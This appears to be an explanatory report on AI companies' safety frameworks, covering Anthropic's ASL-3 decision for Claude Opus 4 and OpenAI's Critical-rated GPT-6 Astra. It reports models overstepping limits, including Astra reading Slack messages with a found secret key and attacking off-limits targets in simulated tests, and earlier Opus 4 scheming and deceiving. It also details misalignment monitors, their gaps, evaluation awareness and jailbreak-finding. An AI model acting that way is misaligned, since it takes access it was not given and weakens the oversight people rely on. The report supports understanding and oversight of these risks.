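Tests for dangerous abilities often give unclear results, so as a precaution the companies have adopted the rule of treating a model as having reached a threshold when they can't rule it out. Anthropic did this with the lower weapons threshold for Mythos 5.1, and before that with Claude Opus 4. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It applied its strictest security to work on the model more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

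Suppose testers think there is a one-in-four chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Without the rule, they would probably report that it hadn't, and the company would release it with ordinary safeguards. With the rule, the company releases it with strict ones. The rule makes the policy's response easier to trigger but doesn't change what that response is, so companies apply strict safeguards more often without refusing more releases.

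Companies probably judge danger more honestly when crossing a threshold only requires stronger safeguards. If it meant cancelling a product worth billions, everyone involved would have a reason to read unclear results as reassuring. A stricter classifier costs much less, so it is easier for a company to admit doubt. But once the safeguards are on, the company has less reason to find out how dangerous the model really is.

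Anthropic's handling of automated AI research has been less clear-cut. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time would have required a similar analysis if the model had crossed the threshold.

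Anthropic has since narrowed that threshold twice. In April it specified that AI must double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity, a much smaller change, isn't enough. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic added that a steady or slowing overall pace doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

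Anthropic says it changed the definition because the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. That is plausible, and a company should fix a bad definition. But Anthropic handled doubt differently with biological weapons, where it assumed the worst and the extra safeguards already existed. It resolved some of the doubt about AI research by tightening the definition of a threshold that would bring much heavier duties if crossed.

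### What happens when a rival is less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to respond if a competitor releases a dangerous model without good safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that this has happened, judges that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

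Competitors can affect the process even when these fairly demanding conditions aren't met, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look more adequate without any formal change to the requirements. OpenAI's duty to announce applies only to formal changes, so it wouldn't cover this case.

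At Anthropic, the equivalent is a marginal risk analysis, which argues that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If Anthropic relies on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. The decision to rely on this argument needs approval from others besides the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

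Anthropic's remaining promises to delay also depend on its competitors. They apply only to a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own match theirs.

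Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation most people worry about. It also holds that none of its models has crossed the research threshold, so neither promise currently applies.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 text included a broader condition, under which its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. Meta built a comparison with other available tools into its definition of critical risk, since a model can't "uniquely" enable an attack that those tools already make possible. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid that problem in their biology thresholds by comparing a model with the tools available in a fixed year, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic's threshold on new weapons. Under those thresholds, a rival's release can weaken a company's response to a finding but can't invalidate the finding.

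The argument for these clauses is that a lone pause may achieve little. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world loses the safety research the careful one would have done. The objection is that every company can say this about its competitors. Each company also judges those competitors from the outside and has a commercial interest in what it concludes.

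### What became of the promise to pause

Companies can also rewrite their policies, and Anthropic has changed its own the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced tests fixed in advance with a more general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and doubled the interval between full assessments to six months. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

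Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy ended the company's pause commitment on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when a model's abilities outran its safety measures, and that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem: the overall risk depends on all developers, so a promise that ignores the others could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

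In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders took this as a broken promise, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the promise had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that down at the start. The critics are right on this point, since Anthropic itself describes the old commitment as holding regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic gave up the promise before the problem it feared had arisen, which makes it hard to trust any later promise to hold under pressure.

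In exchange, Anthropic took on duties it is more likely to fulfil. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It grades its progress on these goals publicly but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that the company finished this in October, almost three months early.

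Anthropic still holds models back. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and that same month it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) put the delay at six weeks and quoted Amodei as willing to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". There is little sign so far that dropping the promise made Anthropic less cautious, but its caution now depends much more on what its executives want, which could change next year. The company is also preparing a policy on the speed of AI research, according to *Anthropic Plans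 AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### What OpenAI added after August 2026

By contrast, OpenAI has added requirements at earlier stages since one of its models got into outside systems during testing. In August it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

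In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes training and testing models in offline environments, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. These measures have the same conditional form as the release rules but apply to the next training run instead of the next launch.

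OpenAI has described most of its new safeguards in announcements rather than in its Preparedness Framework. It promised in August to bring them together in a revised framework, but as of early December 2026 the April 2025 text still appears to be current. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its rules has to piece them together from a policy that predates its first Critical model and a series of posts that the company can replace at any time.

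OpenAI now wants other developers to accept similar conditions. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the company has called for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. That would answer the complaint that a company that holds back alone just falls behind. The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model, on which Astra did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI has not yet proposed a threshold for this check or what a developer would have to do to pass.

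## Why was Claude Opus 4 released under stricter protections?

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, making it the first model released with those protections. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched the same day, stayed at ASL-2, the baseline for every earlier Claude model. Opus 4 got the stricter protections because Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, though its tests hadn't established that it would.

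### The threshold

Anthropic's policy at the time had a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic measured that help against what people could already do with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed an attacker with money and up to a year to spend, but no initial expertise. Anthropic said it was unsure exactly where to draw the line, and it kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would count.

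The public evidence on Opus 4 is almost all about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company, and Anthropic doesn't publish those results.

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is clearly below the threshold. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed it, and they are much harder to run because they usually involve human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, so a high score removes one reason to think the model is below the threshold but doesn't show that the model has crossed it. A steadily improving model can therefore go a long time without the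 tests showing which side of the threshold it is on.

### What the tests found

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

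The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic put the uplift, the ratio of a group's score to the internet-only score, at 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift had been 1.53. Every participant made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, so on this trial alone Anthropic could have argued for ASL-2, but it judged the result too close to the 2.8 threshold. That was sensible with such small groups. Anthropic gives both the 63% and the 25% a range of plus or minus 13 points. At the extremes of those ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or higher than 6 (76% against 12%).

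The upper limit was also impossible to reach, because five times a score of 25% is 125%. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the launch, raises this objection and quotes a reply, evidently from Anthropic, conceding that the metric is "a bit weird" in this respect and saying that the company measures uplift in many ways.

The other biology tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
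|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a virus | Under 50% rules the threshold out; over 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | A complete, workable design for one of ten pathogens | None | None |
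| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

The 83% is the most worrying figure, because it passed the level Anthropic had set for concluding that a model had reached the threshold. The questions with images were no longer informative, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on them. On weapons knowledge, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic considers the grading of that test unreliable. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models. They reported that Opus 4 substantially raised the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

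Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on the two virus tasks, a range that calls for further evaluation under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, mainly because the model did clearly worse than Opus 4 in the uplift trial, the virus tasks and Deloitte's sessions. That decision is reasonable given the evidence as a whole, but no single score cleanly separated the two models.

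*Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI companies, lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial, so few competitors could have had this argument.

### How Anthropic decided

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, compiled the highest scores that any version of the model had reached during training. A second internal team criticised the Red Team's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decided that they couldn't rule out CBRN-3 but could rule out the next threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

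Anthropic called the stricter protections "precautionary and provisional". Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's explanation that it could clearly rule out the risk for every earlier model but not for Opus 4, because the model's knowledge of these weapons had grown. Anthropic might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

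In public, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more alarmed. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, quotes him as saying that someone could try to synthesize something like COVID, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". Kaplan added that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky. The uplift trial gives his first remark only limited support, because it measured written plans. Anthropic itself considers such trials much weaker than real-world evidence, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill.

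### Preparation before the launch

Anthropic could launch under ASL-3 because it had been building the protections for months. In October 2024, it published an outline of planned protections, including access controls, real-time classifiers, slower but more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to jailbreaks. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed some improvement on the biology tests. After releasing that model, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready in time and to start finding faults early.

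Anthropic tested the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, through the security firm HackerOne, offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat them. By the time Opus 4 launched, participants had found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the weakness and paid the finder $25,000.

Anthropic made the main decision before it tested the finished model. It acted on a forecast from the review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the review of Opus 4 then confirmed that the precaution was reasonable. Because nobody had to choose between the launch date and the policy, the case can't show whether the reviewers could have refused. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was preparing early because "we really don't want to impact customers". The policy's threat to delay a launch had probably prompted those preparations months earlier.

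Even if the protections had been late, the policy offered ways to release the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have approved interim measures, such as blocking some answers, provided these gave the same assurance as ASL-3. Anthropic would choose the safe enough measures that changed customers' experience least. It could also have moved the weights to an isolated network until the rest of the security was ready.

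Anthropic would have had to withhold the model from users, or delete its weights if security was inadequate, only if no interim measure was good enough. It expected this to be rare. It would also have had to pause training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place. Missing the deadline would therefore most likely have led to an Opus 4 that refused most biology questions. Anthropic chose to do much the same a year later with Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

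Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic later released a different version. A reader commenting on Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) called it strange that Anthropic didn't bring Apollo back to test the final model. Apollo's concern was separate from the weapons threshold, and as an outside tester it could only advise.

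### What changed for users and staff

Most users would have noticed little, because the classifiers looked for long chains of questions that could guide someone through making a weapon. They weren't meant to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. *Claude 4 You* notes that outside testers who attacked the model's defences with requests about chemical weapons were therefore working outside its strongest protections. Kaplan said that even within biology, Anthropic was concentrating on the worst cases, such as agents that could cause a pandemic.

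The classifiers would still block some legitimate requests. Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of them, with continued monitoring. It also removed users who repeatedly tried to jailbreak the model. The classifiers made the model somewhat more expensive to run.

Anthropic's own staff faced more changes. The company added more than 100 security controls, mostly standard practice at other security-conscious firms. An employee who needed access to the model weights now had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired after a limited time. Work devices would run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code needed extra review, some of which Claude did. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% that ASL-3 would need according to the policy.

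The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours to copy them. At 100 kilobytes a second, the thief needs nearly four months, which gives security staff far longer to notice the traffic and cut it off. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until it would be very hard to finish a theft undetected.

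Anthropic spent money and staff time on these protections, and accepted some inconvenience, to guard against a danger it had not confirmed. That is good evidence that a safety review can impose real costs on a company. The costs were bearable, however. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been able to put ASL-3 in place on its own and at "reasonable costs". The test would have been much harder if the safeguards had threatened a large share of the company's revenue, which was running at more than $2 billion a year at the time of the release.

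### The policy edit before launch

On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. ASL-3 is meant to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not from government hackers who specifically target the company. Before the change, the only insiders it didn't require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

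Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the policy's changelog. It said the concern behind CBRN-3 is that many people could get access to a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding those employees hardly changes the risk. For the policy's threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic was more worried about a model sabotaging the company from within than about theft.

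Critics replied that outsiders didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff may also struggle to stop hackers. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard and had lowered it just in time. This is unproven, but the published reasons don't explain the timing.

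Anthropic's argument about biological weapons is fairly convincing as long as a thief keeps the stolen weights private. It is weaker if the thief sells them or posts them online, because anyone could then run the model without safeguards. Whatever its merits, the change made the standard look negotiable because Anthropic made it in the week before the standard first applied.

Lovely also criticized Anthropic over a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of a model getting close, by the time it reached ASL-3. By May 2025, Anthropic had described the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but not the warning tests or the safeguards. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. The company had dropped the promise about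 tests on March 31, 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels and that keeping the promise would add needless complexity.

The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, since changes need the board's approval. The company may have followed its procedure and still given up a promise shortly before it was due.

Anthropic had grounds for saying that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. It had a written threshold, and the model did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tests most relevant to new weapons. The bigger problem was that Anthropic had no ASL-4 safeguards and no plan for them. It had been able to prepare for ASL-3 because it knew roughly what that level required.

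### What became of the provisional finding

The question about CBRN-3 was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic's review described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

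The largest public trial of this kind began a month after the Opus 4 launch. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks, and a pooled estimate put its advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

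Computer-based tasks gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Anthropic's trial, which used written plans, was closer to this kind of work than to laboratory work. Models of that period probably gave amateurs less practical help than the plan scores suggest. But so few people in either group of the laboratory trial finished that it can't rule out a meaningful benefit, and it provides little evidence about the stronger models that followed.

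Anthropic kept the protections and extended them to its later top models. According to its February 2026 risk report, Claude Opus 4.6 was under ASL-3, and the most capable model still under ASL-2 alone was Sonnet 4, then nine months old. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

The protections didn't cover every use of the models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats over eleven months with the biological weapons filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

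The current policy replaces CBRN-3 with a similar threshold, CB-1. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It did the same for Claude Opus 5, which got the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8, and for Mythos 5.1 in September.

Anthropic's doubt now concerns a higher threshold, CB-2, which covers new weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this much less clear than for earlier models and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the lower threshold because it was unsure whether it had. It didn't formally do the same for Mythos 5 at CB-2, but it blocked nearly all biology questions in the public version, Fable 5, which is a far broader restriction than Opus 4 users faced.

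## How did GPT-6 Astra go from a pause to release in four weeks?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it paused some of its internal work on the model. It could move that fast mainly because the pause was only partial and the released version refuses most of the hacking tasks that had caused the alarm.

### From August 7 to September 3

In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed a large jump in coding and hacking ability. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI published that conclusion the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

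OpenAI was already tightening its security. In July, models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, though Astra was not involved. At a security conference the week of the Astra announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

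The pause applied only to work that didn't meet the new requirements, and that work could resume once staff had brought it into compliance. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, but those were for later versions of Astra, so the September launch didn't have to wait for them.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that further tests had established that Astra was Critical. It also said it would limit the advanced cybersecurity functions to testers at first, and later open them to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue, the more permissive level of access in its Daybreak programme.

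OpenAI released the model on September 3 and repeated the rating in the system card. A limited set of organisations in Daybreak got access first. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By September 29, OpenAI had built a line of always-on agents, called dots, on Astra.

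The four weeks run from the pause to the release. The launch itself may have slipped by much less than those 27 days, since Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, describes the delay as unspecified. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that staging the release, starting with few customers, would also let the company add computing capacity for "a very large model".

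### What Critical means and how Astra reached it

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so they haven't fixed it. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one with extra defences. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them.
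- Given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

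OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra got from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers and withheld the products' names.

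These results are impressive, but two targets are not obviously "many". The security company Irregular, which also tested Astra before launch, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", although Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding to argue for a High rating. To its credit, it chose the more cautious reading of its own definition, though it could still release the model under that reading.

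Later evidence supports the rating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest test of hacking ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network went through a security design review and that its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that Astra and its successor had broken into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had reported only in April that a model had completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

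Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the result measures Astra's capabilities rather than what customers can get it to do. The result came three months too late to influence the launch.

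### What the review changed

The clearest change is in what ordinary customers can do with the model. Security researchers often write a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In cyber red-teaming, where defenders stage attacks on systems they have permission to test, it completed 7.4% and 76.9%. The model is equally skilled in both settings, but the safeguards determine who can use that skill.

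Daybreak Blue also has limits. It lets defenders find, analyse and patch flaws, but in a separate test, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of more arbitrary cyber requests.

At launch, almost nobody had this wider access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a model limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked for the time being. Forlini reports that the version for Daybreak customers also refused to develop exploits. This was because OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and kept its full cyber safeguards on for them, according to the system card. The organisations that got Astra on September 3 therefore had it earlier than other customers, but their version was not yet more powerful. OpenAI plans to allow work such as validating vulnerabilities and analysing malware, according to IT Brief UK.

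To use Daybreak Blue, individuals have to verify their identity and turn on stronger account security, while organisations apply on behalf of their teams. OpenAI is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and countries. It trained Astra with a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, in which the model refuses most dual-use requests, those that could help an attacker as well as a defender.

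Many of the misuse classifiers came from earlier launches. One, introduced with GPT-5.6, monitors the model's internal activity for patterns that often precede harmful answers. OpenAI put more of its new effort into training Astra itself to refuse harmful requests, even when a user disguises them.

The largest addition for customers was monitoring for misaligned behaviour. A separate system reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works and looks for signs that the model is going beyond its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or deleting files without permission. The system can pause or end the task. In some products, including Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then be able to review what happened and let Astra continue. For developers using OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

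OpenAI had first built this monitoring for its own staff's use of Astra, where it can alert a person who then stops the work. The company also encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them, and moved its own risky tests into isolated environments. It promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations testing the model.

OpenAI warned that the monitors could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company also acknowledged the restrictions would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that without proper safeguards the same abilities "could also make attackers more effective".

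### What part did the White House play?

OpenAI appears to have decided on the delay before telling the US government. A White House official told Axios in August that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release. It had briefed selected companies on a framework that week, but the companies didn't know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

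OpenAI submitted Astra for government review before the launch. Forlini describes the arrangement as a voluntary agreement between technology companies and the administration, with unpublished terms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government. When they pressed him for details, he declined, saying he didn't want to misstate how the process works.

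A government review took place, but no public evidence shows that it caused the delay, changed the terms of release or could have stopped the launch. By contrast, OpenAI publicly attributed GPT-5.6's limited preview partly to a government request. Officials may have asked for changes to Astra in private, but on the available evidence, the pause and the restrictions were OpenAI's own decisions.

### The remaining risks and the case for release

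OpenAI was fairly open about what its safeguards might miss. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. Its automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for serious ones. An attacker could also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across several accounts, or take over a vetted defender's account.

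The monitoring for misaligned behaviour has gaps as well. It runs alongside the model without holding up each action, so Astra could do damage before the system intervenes. OpenAI doesn't apply it to one older developer interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the system can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work. Astra's written reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Axios reported that OpenAI regarded the decline as serious.

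OpenAI's leadership nevertheless decided that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Both relied on an internal Safeguards Report, a summary of which is public. The report considered three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at major financial institutions costing billions of dollars.

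OpenAI's case for release relies on several layers of protection against malicious users, including refusals, classifiers, bans and vetting, so that an attacker has to get past more than one. For harm that the model causes on its own initiative, OpenAI relies mostly on evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
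| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Seriously overstepped in simulated versions of real coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had previously given to its models. Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. OpenAI saw no sign of a broader plan against its users in any of the 34 cases.

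AISI's own tests before the launch were less reassuring. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. In some runs, it invented false identities and tried to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

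Astra often remarked in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and sometimes it correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows the environment is fake, the 12% overstates the danger. AISI didn't know whether that was the case and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card.

The same uncertainty affects the favourable results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which had three days with a nearly final version, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

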